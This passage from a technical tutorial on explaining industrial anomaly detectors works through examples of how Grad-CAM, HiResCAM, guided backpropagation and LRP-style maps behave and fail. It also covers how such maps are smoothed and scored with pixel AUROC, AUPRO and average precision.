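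where $c_k$ is the normal value. Every position contributes $1/Z$ to the average, so the gradient is the same at every position of a channel and the Grad-CAM weight is

$$\alpha_k=\frac{2(z_k-c_k)}{Z}.$$

The weight is positive if the image contains more of a feature than normal and negative if it contains less.

Take a product with four identical pins, one in each cell of a 2-by-2 grid, and a channel that outputs 1 wherever there is a pin. The normal average is $c=1$. If the bottom-right pin is missing, the average falls to $z=0.75$ and the score rises from 0 to 0.0625. The weight is $2(0.75-1)/4=-0.125$, and

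$$-0.125\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\1&0\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}-0.125&-0.125\\-0.125&0\end{bmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;M=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

The map is blank, as it would be for a perfect product. Reversing the sign of the score does not help, because the map then marks the three intact pins and leaves the gap dark.

An extra part causes a different problem. Suppose the normal product has three pins, so that $c=0.75$, and a fourth appears by mistake. The weight is now $0.125$ and the map has the same value in all four cells. The map doesn't show which pin is extra, but it describes the detector correctly, because the score depends only on the average and removing any one of the four pins would bring it back to normal.

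A real network has hundreds of channels, and one of them may respond to whatever a missing part exposes. Suppose the example had a second channel that outputs 1 for bare board and normally outputs 0. With one pin missing, its average would be 0.25, its weight would be $+0.125$, and the map would mark the gap. Whether the map fails to mark a gap therefore depends on the product being inspected. Failure is most likely where a missing part exposes a surface that the chosen layer hardly responds to, or one that is common elsewhere in the image.

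The published evidence on missing parts is suggestive at best. The whole-image detector in *CutPaste* fits the calculation closely, because it scores averaged features with a Gaussian. *CutPaste* lists missing components in cables and missing or displaced components in transistors among its localisation failures, along with flipped metal nuts and dyed tiles, but does not specify whether the Grad-CAM map or the patch map failed. The patch map evidently had more trouble with these categories too, since its four lowest pixel AUROCs, between 90.0% and 93.1%, are for cable, tile, transistor and metal nut. Sohn and colleagues could have made their eyeglasses experiment a cleaner test by swapping the classes, so that a bare face was the anomaly and the map had to mark the missing glasses.

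If the parts always appear in the same place, comparing each activation with its normal value at that position solves the problem in the example. Write $\bar A^k_{ij}$ for the average feature map of normal images and replace the weighted sum with

$$\sum_k\alpha_k\big(A^k_{ij}-\bar A^k_{ij}\big).$$

For the missing pin, this gives $-0.125\times(0-1)=0.125$ at the gap and zero at the three intact pins. The method relies on good alignment, because a shifted product would differ from the average nearly everywhere. Li and colleagues used a related idea in their patch detector, fitting a separate normal model at each location for the eight categories whose objects are aligned. They report that this was particularly useful for missing or displaced components.

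### What averaging the gradients hides

Averaging the gradients lost nothing in the missing-pin example because they were all equal, but they differed in the earlier 2-by-2 example. There, the second channel had a gradient of $+0.5$ in the bottom-right corner, the only place where it was active, and $-0.5$ everywhere else. Its activation in that corner raised the anomaly score, but its average gradient was negative, so Grad-CAM removed the corner from the map.

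*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) makes this objection in general form. Once a channel has a single weight, its contribution to the map can only copy the pattern of its feature map or invert it. It cannot show that the same feature raises the score in one place and lowers it in another. The proposed alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the channels:

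$$M^{\text{HiRes}}_{ij}=\sum_k \frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}.$$

In the example, this gives $\begin{bmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}$, so both corners appear. *Through the Static* (2025), a study of malware converted into images, repeats the criticism and attributes blurring in Grad-CAM maps to the averaging step. Despite its name, HiResCAM produces a grid the same size as Grad-CAM's when applied to the same layer, so it does not recover a scratch smaller than a cell.

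Averaging may help by smoothing out noise in individual gradients. When Selvaraju and colleagues replaced the average with the maximum gradient, localisation error rose from 59.65% to 59.96%, and they suggested that a maximum is more sensitive to noise. But the increase was small and they did not test position-by-position gradients, so the objection still applies to any score whose gradient varies across the grid.

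How much Grad-CAM and HiResCAM differ for an anomaly detector depends on the score. If the detector averages the feature maps of its last layer, as *CutPaste* does, the gradient is the same at every position in a feature map, and the two methods return the same map. They can differ at an earlier layer, or when the score compares features position by position or takes the highest patch score. With the highest patch score, HiResCAM highlights only the area that influences that patch, whereas Grad-CAM can also highlight other places where the same channels are active.

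HiResCAM also fails on a missing part, because it too multiplies the gradient by an activation that may be zero. Suppose a detector compares each cell with its normal value and adds up the squared differences. With the bottom-right pin missing, the gradient is $-2$ at the gap and zero elsewhere. HiResCAM computes $-2\times 0=0$ at the gap and $0\times 1=0$ at the intact pins, so the whole map is blank. The squared differences are 1 at the gap and zero at the three pins. When a detector computes a difference at each position, showing those differences is better than running either method.

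### Building the map into training

In *Attention Guided Anomaly Localization in Images*, Venkataramanan, Peng and colleagues (2019) train a detector, CAVGA, to produce a Grad-CAM map that covers everything normal in an image. They treat whatever the map leaves out as anomalous.

CAVGA is a variational autoencoder, meaning an autoencoder whose code has some built-in randomness. It also has a second network that pushes the rebuilt images to look realistic. The code keeps the layout of a grid, so it has feature maps to which Grad-CAM applies. With the map $A$ scaled to lie between 0 and 1, training on normal images adds the penalty

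$$L_{ae}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i,j}(1-A_{ij}),$$

where $|A|$ is the number of cells. The penalty is zero if the map is fully bright everywhere, and it enters the total training loss with a weight of 0.01. For a new image, the anomaly map is $1-A$.

In principle, this approach can mark a missing part. In the example with four pins, the map of $-s$ marked the three intact pins. Dividing that map by its maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives $\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}$, which marks the gap. With an ordinary detector, the inverted map would also highlight any plain background where the channels are inactive. The penalty is meant to prevent this by training the network to respond to every normal region.

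A second version of CAVGA also trains on a few defective images, 35 in total for MVTec AD, each with an image-level label but no mask. It adds a classifier with the outputs "normal" and "anomalous". On normal images that the classifier gets right, training pushes the "normal" map to cover the whole image and the "anomalous" map to disappear.

Venkataramanan and colleagues trained each version with and without its map penalty. The figures below show intersection over union, averaged over the 15 categories of MVTec AD. Intersection over union is the area shared by the predicted and true defect divided by the area covered by either, so a perfect match scores 1.

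| Training images | Form of the code | Without map penalty | With map penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal only | Flattened list | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Normal only | Grid | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Normal and 35 defective | Flattened list | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Normal and 35 defective | Grid | 0.48 | 0.60 |

The penalty improved the score in all four comparisons, by 0.10 to 0.14. This is fairly strong evidence that training can make a Grad-CAM map better at finding defects. The comparison with other detectors is less striking. When trained on normal images, CAVGA scored 0.47 with a pretrained ResNet-18 and 0.41 with a smaller network, which Venkataramanan and colleagues used to make the comparison fairer. The best other detector scored 0.39. CAVGA also located defects poorly when they had little contrast with their surroundings.

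A map can localise defects better without explaining the alarm. The version trained only on normal images flags an image by the difference between the image and its reconstruction, but its map comes from the code in the middle of the network, and Venkataramanan and colleagues do not name the number they differentiate to get the weights. An engineer could use this version to find the defect and still need a separate map of the reconstruction error to learn why the alarm went off. In the version with a classifier, the map is more closely tied to the alarm because the classifier both raises the alarm and supplies the gradients for the map. But the penalty still favours maps that cover normal surfaces, whether or not the classifier's output depends on those surfaces.

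## Computing a guided-backpropagation map, and why it tends to redraw the image

Guided backpropagation avoids Grad-CAM's coarse grid by carrying the signal back to the pixels. The resulting map looks much sharper than a plain gradient, but theory and experiments on classifiers suggest that much of this sharpness comes from the input image, regardless of which output the map is supposed to explain.

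### The rule at each ReLU

Suppose a ReLU received the input $h$ in the forward pass. In the backward pass, a signal $R$ arrives from the layer above, and the ReLU passes a signal $T$ to the layer below. The plain gradient, an older method called the deconvnet, and guided backpropagation differ only in when they let $R$ through:

$$T_{\text{gradient}}=\mathbf 1[h>0]\,R,\qquad T_{\text{deconvnet}}=\mathbf 1[R>0]\,R,\qquad T_{\text{guided}}=\mathbf 1[h>0]\,\mathbf 1[R>0]\,R,$$

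where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For three ReLUs, the rules work out as follows.

| | ReLU 1 | ReLU 2 | ReLU 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input $h$ | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Incoming signal $R$ | −3 | 5 | 4 |
| Plain gradient | −3 | 0 | 4 |
| Deconvnet | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The plain gradient is zero at ReLU 2 because a small change in that ReLU's input leaves its output at zero and so doesn't affect the score. The deconvnet doesn't apply this condition, so it passes the 5. Guided backpropagation applies both this condition and the deconvnet's, which leaves only the 4.

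In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used the deconvnet for a different purpose, to see what kind of pattern activates a given feature map. They kept one activation, set the others in its layer to zero, and ran the layers in reverse to reconstruct the part of the image that caused it. They also set negative values in the reconstruction to zero, because feature maps are never negative after a ReLU. That is reasonable for reconstructing a feature map, but harder to justify for a signal that measures how a score responds to a feature, because the response can be negative.

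The reconstructions showed what excited the features. When Zeiler and Fergus covered the corresponding part of a photograph with a grey square, the activity in the feature map dropped sharply. But an accurate picture of what excites a feature does not necessarily explain the classifier's output. In one of their photographs, the strongest feature responded to people's faces, while the output depended on a dog.

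*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, along with networks that had no max-pooling layers. The deconvnet positions its reconstruction using the recorded location of each pooling maximum, which these networks lacked. The guided rule instead gets its information about the image from the ReLUs, because $\mathbf 1[h>0]$ depends on which ReLUs the image activated.

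In most software, an engineer installs the guided rule by attaching a short function to every ReLU. The engineer can easily miss some, such as those the code calls as a plain function instead of as a named layer. Missed ReLUs keep the ordinary rule, so the program returns a mixture of the two methods without an error message. The engineer can catch this by checking that the number of intercepted ReLUs matches the number in the network.

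### Why the result is not a gradient

Negating the target negates its gradient. If the incoming signal in the table becomes $(3,-5,-4)$, the plain rule returns $(3,0,-4)$, the exact negative of its earlier result. The guided rule returns $(3,0,0)$, which is nonzero at a different ReLU than before.

In a network with one layer of ReLUs and a linear output, the guided map equals the ordinary gradient of a second network, made by deleting every negative output weight from the first. With more layers, the signals that the rule deletes depend on the image, and in general the guided map is not the gradient of any quantity.

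A two-pixel example shows this. Two positive brightness values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, pass unchanged through a first layer of ReLUs. A second layer then computes the score $s=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)$. When $x_1>x_2$, the gradient is $(1,-1)$, but the guided map is $(1,0)$ because guided backpropagation sets the $-1$ to zero at the first-layer ReLU. When $x_1<x_2$, the gradient and the guided map are both zero. We can now start at $(1,2)$, change one pixel at a time and return to the start.

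| Change | True change in score | Change predicted by the guided map |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ from 1 to 3 | +1 | +1 |
| $x_2$ from 2 to 4 | −1 | 0 |
| $x_1$ from 3 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_2$ from 4 to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | +1 |

No function of the two pixels can have a higher value after a round trip to the same image, so the guided map is not the gradient of any function. Gradient code can be checked by nudging the input and comparing the change in score with the change predicted from the gradient. A guided map will fail this check even when the code is right, so it makes sense to run the check before switching on the guided rule.

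Removing negative signals also makes the map look sharp. Each pixel affects the score through many paths, some raising it and some lowering it. In a plain gradient, these effects partly cancel, and what remains varies erratically from one pixel to the next, so the map looks grainy. The guided rule removes the negative signals at every layer, so the remaining ones tend to add up.

### Scores that rise because a feature is weaker

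For an anomaly detector, the deleted signals may be the ones that matter. The cases below are calculations from the rule, not published results.

Suppose a detector's last convolutional layer ends in ReLUs, and the detector computes its score from averaged feature maps, as in the missing-pin example. A worn part has lost most of its gloss and has slightly more specks than usual. Without the constant factor from averaging, the signals are as follows.

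| Feature | Normal value | Worn part | Share of score | Signal $2(z-c)$ | After the guided rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloss | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.64 | −1.6 | 0 |
| Specks | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The guided map shows only the specks, which account for less than 2% of the score. If the specks were at their normal level, the map would be blank, as it would be for the product with a missing pin. Differentiating $-s$ keeps the gloss signal, but the map then tends to mark the surface that is still glossy, as Grad-CAM marked the intact pins.

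The rule can even hide a defect that the early layers detect clearly. Suppose a scratch detector in an earlier layer feeds into the gloss feature with a weight of −1, so that scratches lower the gloss value. The chain rule multiplies the gloss feature's gradient of −1.6 by −1, so the plain gradient at the scratch detector is 1.6. Guided backpropagation has already set the −1.6 to zero, so nothing reaches the scratch detector along this path.

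In a teacher-student detector, the gradient signals entering the two networks have opposite signs. If both networks in the one-number example, teacher $T=3x$ and student $S=2x$, end in a ReLU, then at $x=1$ the teacher contributes $2\cdot 3=6$ to the gradient and the student $-2\cdot 2=-4$, which gives the correct total of 2. The guided rule blocks the student's negative signal and returns 6. In general, the map shows what excites whichever network has the stronger feature, rather than what makes the two networks disagree.

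An engineer can measure how much the rule deletes at the top of the network by summing the absolute signals at the last ReLUs before and after applying it. For the worn part, 0.2 out of 1.8 remains, or 11%. With so little left, the plain gradient is the better choice, even though it is grainy. If the features come from a linear layer without a ReLU, the signal first passes through that layer's weights, so the engineer takes the sums at the next ReLUs below.

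### Guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues combined Grad-CAM's rough location with the fine detail of guided backpropagation in a method called Guided Grad-CAM. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write it as a pixel-by-pixel product:

$$E_{\text{Guided Grad-CAM}}=E_{\text{Grad-CAM}}\odot E_{\text{guided}}.$$

An invented example with three places on a metal part shows the effect of each factor.

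| Place | Grad-CAM | Guided map | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Engraved letter beside it | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Rim of the part, far away | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Multiplying the guided map by the Grad-CAM map removes the rim. It cannot separate the scratch from the letter, because both lie under the same Grad-CAM blob, so their relative strength in the product depends on the guided map alone, where the letter is stronger. All the fine structure in the product, including any thin, precise line, comes from guided backpropagation. The product is also blank wherever either map is zero, so it has trouble with missing parts, as Grad-CAM does, and with weakened features, as guided backpropagation does.

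### How random weights can reproduce a photograph

When Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) offer a reason in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They argue that guided backpropagation partly recovers the input image, and prove it for a small network with random weights.

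Their network has an input layer, one convolutional layer with ReLUs, and a fully connected output layer. Write $y_j$ for the $j$-th patch of the image, $w_i$ for the $i$-th kernel, and $V_{ij,k}$ for the weight that connects kernel $i$ at patch $j$ to output $k$. Then

$$f_k(x)=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}V_{ij,k}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^\top y_j),$$

and the guided map adds up, at each patch, the kernels that respond to it and have a positive output weight:

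$$\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(V_{ij,k})\;\mathbf 1[w_i^\top y_j>0]\;w_i.$$

Take a two-pixel patch, $(1,0)$, and four kernels, $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. Each kernel occurs twice, once with output weight 1 and once with −1. Only $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ respond to the patch.

- Guided backpropagation keeps the responding kernels with weight 1 and returns $(1,1)+(1,-1)=(2,0)$, which is twice the patch.
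- The plain gradient also includes their copies with weight −1, and everything cancels to $(0,0)$.
- The deconvnet ignores which kernels responded, so it adds up all four with weight 1 and also gets $(0,0)$.

For the patch $(0,1)$, guided backpropagation returns $(0,2)$. The map follows the image even though the kernels are untrained. Each kernel that responds to a patch points partly in the patch's direction, and the parts that point elsewhere cancel. In a real random network, the cancellation is imperfect, so the plain gradient and the deconvnet leave noise instead of zero.

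The theorem makes this general. If all weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$, the average contribution at patch $j$ is

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(V)\big]\;\mathbb E\big[\mathbf 1[w^\top y_j>0]\,w\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j\rVert}.$$

With enough kernels, the actual sum comes close to this average. Adding up the overlapping patches and rescaling gives $s_k^{\text{guided}}(x)\approx x$. The right-hand side contains neither the weights nor the output $k$, so explaining a different output gives the same picture. A companion theorem shows that plain-gradient and deconvnet maps both approach random noise in the same network.

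The last step also ignores the image borders and assumes that every patch has the same length $\lVert y_j\rVert$, but real patches differ in length. In an evenly lit area of brightness $b$, a 3-by-3 grey-scale patch has length $3b$. Nine patches cover each pixel, and each contributes $b/(3b) = 1/3$, apart from the common constant, so the pixel receives 3 whatever $b$ is. Bright and dark flat areas therefore come out the same, and the remaining variation comes from local differences. The recovered picture is closer to a contrast-adjusted copy of the photograph than to the photograph itself.

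The acknowledgements credit Leon Sixt with pointing out an error in the proof of the recovery theorem but do not describe it. The printed proof still contains a small error. A kernel that does not respond contributes exactly zero, but the proof spreads these contributions over a plane through zero. Their average is zero either way, so the theorem still holds. In the companion theorem, the error makes the variance of the plain gradient about twice as large as it should be in nearly every direction, but rescaling removes that factor and the map is still noise.

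The number of kernels needed to recover the image grows with the size of the patch each one covers. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand kernels are enough for an error below 0.1 when each covers 3 by 3 colour pixels, or 27 values. In a fully connected network, each unit covers the whole image, which has 150,528 values at a common input size, and by the same formula the network would need millions of units. Recovery therefore depends on the small local kernels of a CNN as well as on the guided rule.

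### Evidence from deeper and trained networks

Nie and colleagues tested the prediction on a photograph of a cat. In a random CNN with one convolutional layer of 256 kernels, only the guided map was recognisable. In a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three methods produced noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller version of the photograph, the fully connected network recovered the image less well than a CNN with 64 kernels. Adding max-pooling to the random CNN made the deconvnet map recognisable too. Max-pooling mostly selects active units, which restores the condition $h>0$ that the deconvnet omits.

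According to their analysis, depth makes little difference. In a deep network with random weights, the signal that reaches the first layer from above behaves approximately like a set of independent random numbers with mean zero. The guided rule keeps the positive ones, and the first layer then redraws the image as before. This argument is approximate because it ignores the small effect of each weight on whether a unit is active, but it is consistent with the experiment. In a VGG-16, a classifier with 16 layers of weights, both guided backpropagation and the deconvnet reproduced the photograph in fine detail when the weights were random.

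In a trained network, first-layer kernels mostly respond to edges, so patches without edges drop out of the map, and later layers remove more of the background. The map from a trained VGG-16 is a partial copy of the image. To find out which layers do the filtering, Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights up to a certain layer and left the rest random. The map kept changing as they added trained convolutional layers, but once those were all loaded, it looked almost the same whether the final dense layers were trained or random. A guided map therefore contains information about a trained network, but mostly about which patterns its convolutional layers let through.

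Their theoretical argument that the choice of output does not matter after training is weaker. They plotted the weights leading into two randomly chosen units of the first dense layer, found nearly identical distributions, and concluded that the two units would have nearly identical guided maps. But a distribution does not show which weight belongs to which feature. The weight lists $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ have the same distribution but respond to opposite patterns. Many anomaly detectors also have no such dense layer, because they average the last feature maps or compare them position by position.

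The experiments support the conclusion better than this argument does. Nie and colleagues compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes on 10,000 photographs. In both the random and the trained VGG-16, the guided maps differed far less than the plain gradients did. The small difference between guided maps is more informative than the large difference between plain gradients, because the large difference also appears in the random network, where the plain gradients are noise.

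In another test, they made almost invisible changes to a photograph of a panda until the trained network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed markedly, but the guided map hardly changed. This is only one image, but users should worry about cases like it, where the output is very different and the explanation is almost the same. Maps from ResNet-50, a deeper network with shortcut connections between layers, were similar but had a grid-like texture.

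For a photograph of a machined part, guided backpropagation will probably produce a drawing of the part's edges with some of the background removed. A scratch is an edge, so it will usually appear, along with engraved letters, holes and the outline of the part. Its presence in the map is therefore weak evidence that it caused the alarm.

### Edges from a single convolution

Plain gradients can mark edges too, even without training. Adebayo and colleagues show why with a network that applies one 3-by-3 kernel $w$ to a grey-scale image, passes the result through ReLUs and adds everything up:

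$$l(x)=\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{ReLU}\big((w*x)_{ij}\big),\qquad \frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}.$$

Here $w*x$ is the convolution, and $a$ is 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. Pixel brightness affects the gradient only through the on-off pattern of the nine ReLUs around each pixel. In a uniform area, these ReLUs are all on or all off, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, some are on and others off, and the gradient takes a different value.

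A single row of pixels is enough to see it. The kernel is $(-1,3,-1)$, and the row continues unchanged on both sides.

| Brightness | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ReLU active | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Gradient | 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient is 1 in both uniform areas, although one is five times as bright as the other, and it changes only around the edge. A fainter edge may not change the gradient at all. For example, if the bright side had a brightness of 0.15, every ReLU would stay on and the gradient would be 1 everywhere.

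This is consistent with the result that plain gradients of a random network are noise, because the two networks have different output weights. Adebayo and colleagues add up the ReLUs, so every output weight is 1. No negative signal reaches a ReLU on the backward pass, so the plain gradient and the guided map are identical. In the network that Nie and colleagues analyse, the output weights have both signs, and the edge patterns from different kernels cancel unless the guided rule first removes those with negative weights.

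A detector that averages its feature maps lies between these cases. With a single convolutional layer, the gradient of its squared distance is

$$\nabla_x s=\sum_k\frac{2(z_k-c_k)}{Z}\,E_k,$$

where $E_k$ is the edge pattern for kernel $k$, calculated as in the table. The anomaly score determines how strongly each pattern enters and with which sign. It has no influence on where the edges lie within a pattern. A scratch and an engraved line that switch the same ReLUs on and off are equally bright in the map, even if the line belongs there.

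Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that a similar principle may hold for stacked layers. They also compared guided maps from a large trained classifier with the output of an ordinary edge detector, and the two looked very similar, though not identical. Nie and colleagues made a similar comparison with a simple vertical-edge detector and found that guided backpropagation also removes some of the background.

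### Chains of non-negative matrices

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) proves a separate theorem that explains why some other methods ignore the later layers of a network. The paper studies methods that send a custom "relevance" signal backwards instead of the gradient. Its theorem does not apply to guided backpropagation, although people sometimes cite it against that method.

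Many of these methods use the $z^+$ rule, which divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. If three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2, they receive 75%, 25% and 0% of the relevance. The rule turns each layer into a matrix without negative entries. The map is the product of these matrices and the starting signal at the output, $v$, written $A_1A_2\cdots A_n v$.

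Repeated multiplication by a non-negative matrix pushes everything towards one direction. For example,

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{bmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{bmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{bmatrix},\qquad A^4=\begin{bmatrix}41&40\\40&41\end{bmatrix}.$$

The starting signals $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have nothing in common, but after four layers they become $(41,40)$ and $(40,41)$. Once the program has divided each map by its maximum, nobody could tell them apart. The cosine similarity of the two columns, which is 1 when they point the same way, rises from 0.8 for $A$ to 0.9997 for $A^4$. Changing one sign prevents this:

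$$B=\begin{bmatrix}2&-1\\1&2\end{bmatrix},\qquad B^4=\begin{bmatrix}-7&-24\\24&-7\end{bmatrix}.$$

The columns of $B^4$ are still at right angles, so different starting signals still lead to different maps.

The theorem applies to an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that converges to a limit. The product of these matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, whose columns all point in the same direction, unless the limit has a column of zeros or two columns at right angles. This exception matters for convolutions because a 1-by-1 convolution does not mix positions. The signals therefore converge only within each position, and the layers above can still determine how bright each position is. Overlapping 3-by-3 kernels do mix positions, but more slowly than dense layers, and this speed matters because real networks have a limited number of layers. In simulations with random non-negative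 matrices shaped like the layers of VGG-16, the columns pointed in the same direction to within rounding error after seven multiplications.

Sixt and colleagues also measured the effect in classifiers by sending pairs of random signals backwards through the network and calculating the cosine similarity of the results. The evidence differs between methods.

| Method | Do different starting signals end up in the same direction? |
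|---|---|
| Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with the $z^+$ rule | Yes, by the theorem and in measurements |
| PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which replace or rescale the weights using patterns estimated from data | Yes in measurements, with partial theoretical support |
| Guided backpropagation, deconvnet, and RectGrad, which keeps only the largest signals | Yes in measurements, but the theorem does not apply |
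| DeepLIFT, which compares the input with a reference input | No |
| Plain gradient, and LRP with the basic rule that keeps both signs | No |

The theorem does not apply to guided backpropagation, because its weight matrices keep their negative entries. Guided backpropagation removes negative signals, and which signals are negative depends on the starting signal, so the backward pass is not a fixed chain of matrices. Sixt and colleagues call this a different kind of failure and refer to the analysis by Nie and colleagues. The theorem does not apply to Grad-CAM either, because Grad-CAM uses ordinary gradients.

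DeepLIFT provides the best evidence that negative values keep the maps from converging. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each influence the other at every layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed only this interaction, the maps converged, as the theorem predicts.

The theorem matters here because LRP is a common alternative to gradient maps, and Kauffmann and colleagues used it to map their anomaly detectors. Whether an LRP map can ignore later layers depends on the variant. Some practitioners use the sign-preserving rule for the dense layers at the top and a rule that favours positive contributions for the convolutions. In VGG-16, this let the output change the brightness of whole regions, but not the details within them. It did not solve the problem in ResNet-50, which averages its last feature maps. Every position therefore starts with the same signal, and the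 convolutions below then mix a grid of only 7 by 7 positions. Many anomaly detectors average a ResNet's features in the same way, so an LRP map of one should use a rule that keeps negative contributions throughout the network.

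## Cleaning the map and scoring it against marked defects

Raw gradient maps are grainy, so engineers usually smooth them before showing them to an operator or comparing them with a defect mask. This smoothing can matter more than the choice of gradient method. In the main experiment comparing the two, a simple blur raised every method's score by more than the methods' scores differed.

### Blurring and opening

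A Gaussian blur replaces each map value with a weighted average of the values around it. The weight at distance $d$ is proportional to $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, so a larger $\sigma$ blurs more. *Multiresolution Knowledge Distillation for Anomaly Detection* (Salehi, Sadjadi and colleagues, 2020) used $\sigma=4$ on images of 128 by 128 pixels. This shrinks noise that is independent from pixel to pixel to about a fourteenth of its original size. A uniform bright square 20 pixels wide keeps 98% of its height at the centre, but a single bright pixel keeps only 1%. The blur therefore reduces noise while preserving large defects, but it can erase tiny ones.

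Morphological opening removes bright specks. It replaces each value with the lowest value in a small window around it (erosion), then replaces each result with the highest value in the same window (dilation). With a window of three, the row 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 0 becomes 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 0. The lone 5 disappears and the wider patch survives, but a scratch one pixel wide would disappear too.

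Salehi and colleagues blur the map and then open it with a window of 3 by 3 pixels. The opening removes little, because a blur with $\sigma=4$ spreads even a single pixel over a much wider area. Opening lowers the peak of the resulting spot by only 3% to 6%, depending on the shape of the window.

The order of the other steps matters more, because blurring signed gradients makes neighbouring values of $+1$ and $-1$ cancel, whereas taking absolute values first makes the same area uniformly bright. The formula in Salehi and colleagues' paper blurs the derivative without taking absolute values. Anyone who reports a score for a blurred map should state the order, the blur width and the image size, since $\sigma=4$ covers a much larger part of a 128-pixel image than of a 1,024-pixel one.

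### Pixel AUROC, per-region overlap and average precision

The most common measure is pixel AUROC, the chance that a defective pixel scores higher than a sound one. It needs no threshold, and a map that ranks pixels at random scores 50%. However, defects are small, so a map can rank many sound pixels above the defect with little drop in AUROC.

Suppose a photograph has 10,000 pixels, of which 10 belong to a scratch, and a map gives its 500 highest values to an engraved logo and the next 10 to the scratch. Each scratch pixel still outranks 9,490 of the 9,990 defect-free pixels, so the pixel AUROC is 95%. But an operator who looked at the brightest 5% of the map would see only the logo.

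Large defects also outweigh small ones, as *A Prototype-Based Neural Network for Image Anomaly Detection and Localization* (2023) points out. Per-region overlap (PRO) gives every marked region the same weight. At a threshold $t$, it measures what share of each region lies above the threshold and averages these shares:

$$\mathrm{PRO}(t)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{|\{p\in C_k: M_p>t\}|}{|C_k|},$$

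where $C_1,\dots,C_K$ are the marked regions and $M_p$ is the map value at pixel $p$. Lowering the threshold covers more of each region but also more sound pixels. The usual summary, AUPRO, is the area under the curve of PRO against the share of sound pixels above the threshold. *LACToS* (2026), for example, stops the curve where that share reaches 30%. Dividing the area by 0.3 gives a perfect map a score of 100%.

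A third measure, average precision, ranks the pixels from highest map value to lowest. For each defective pixel, it calculates the share of pixels up to and including that one that are defective, then averages these shares. The table below compares the three measures on the map with the logo and on a second invented map. The second image has a 990-pixel stain, which the map ranks above everything else, and a 10-pixel scratch, which it ranks below everything else.

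| Map | Pixel AUROC | AUPRO | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo ranked above a small scratch | 95% | 83% | 1% |
| Large stain found, small scratch missed | 99% | 50% | 99% |

Missing the scratch lowers AUPRO, and wrongly highlighting the logo lowers average precision. Pixel AUROC stays high in both cases, so all three are worth reporting.

Studies also differ in which pixels they compare. *LACToS* pools the pixels of all test images in a category, including defect-free images. Liznerski and colleagues calculate a separate score for each defective image and average the scores. Suppose one image has values of 0.9 on the defect and 0.5 elsewhere, and another has 0.4 on the defect and 0.1 elsewhere. Each image alone scores 100%. If both images have the same number of defective pixels and the same number of sound pixels, the pooled score is 75%, because the second defect has a lower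 value than the first image's background. Pooling therefore also tests whether values are comparable across images.

### Three gradient methods on one detector

Salehi and colleagues compared plain gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad on the same teacher-student detector. SmoothGrad adds a little random noise to several copies of the image and averages their gradients:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x s(x+\varepsilon_i).$$

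A Gaussian blur averages the gradients of neighbouring pixels. SmoothGrad averages each pixel's gradient over several noisy copies of the image, so it needs a forward and a backward pass for every copy.

The teacher in their detector is VGG-16, pretrained on everyday photographs. A smaller student network is trained only on normal images to imitate the teacher's outputs at four max-pooling layers. The student has no bias terms, the constants that a layer normally adds to its sums. With them, it could match the teacher well on near-identical products by learning to output the same features for every image.

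The anomaly score is the disagreement between the two networks. Write $T_l$ and $S_l$ for the teacher's and student's features at layer $l$, and $N_l$ for the number of values in that layer. Apart from a constant, the score is

$$s=\sum_l\frac{1}{N_l}\lVert T_l-S_l\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_l\big(1-\cos(T_l,S_l)\big).$$

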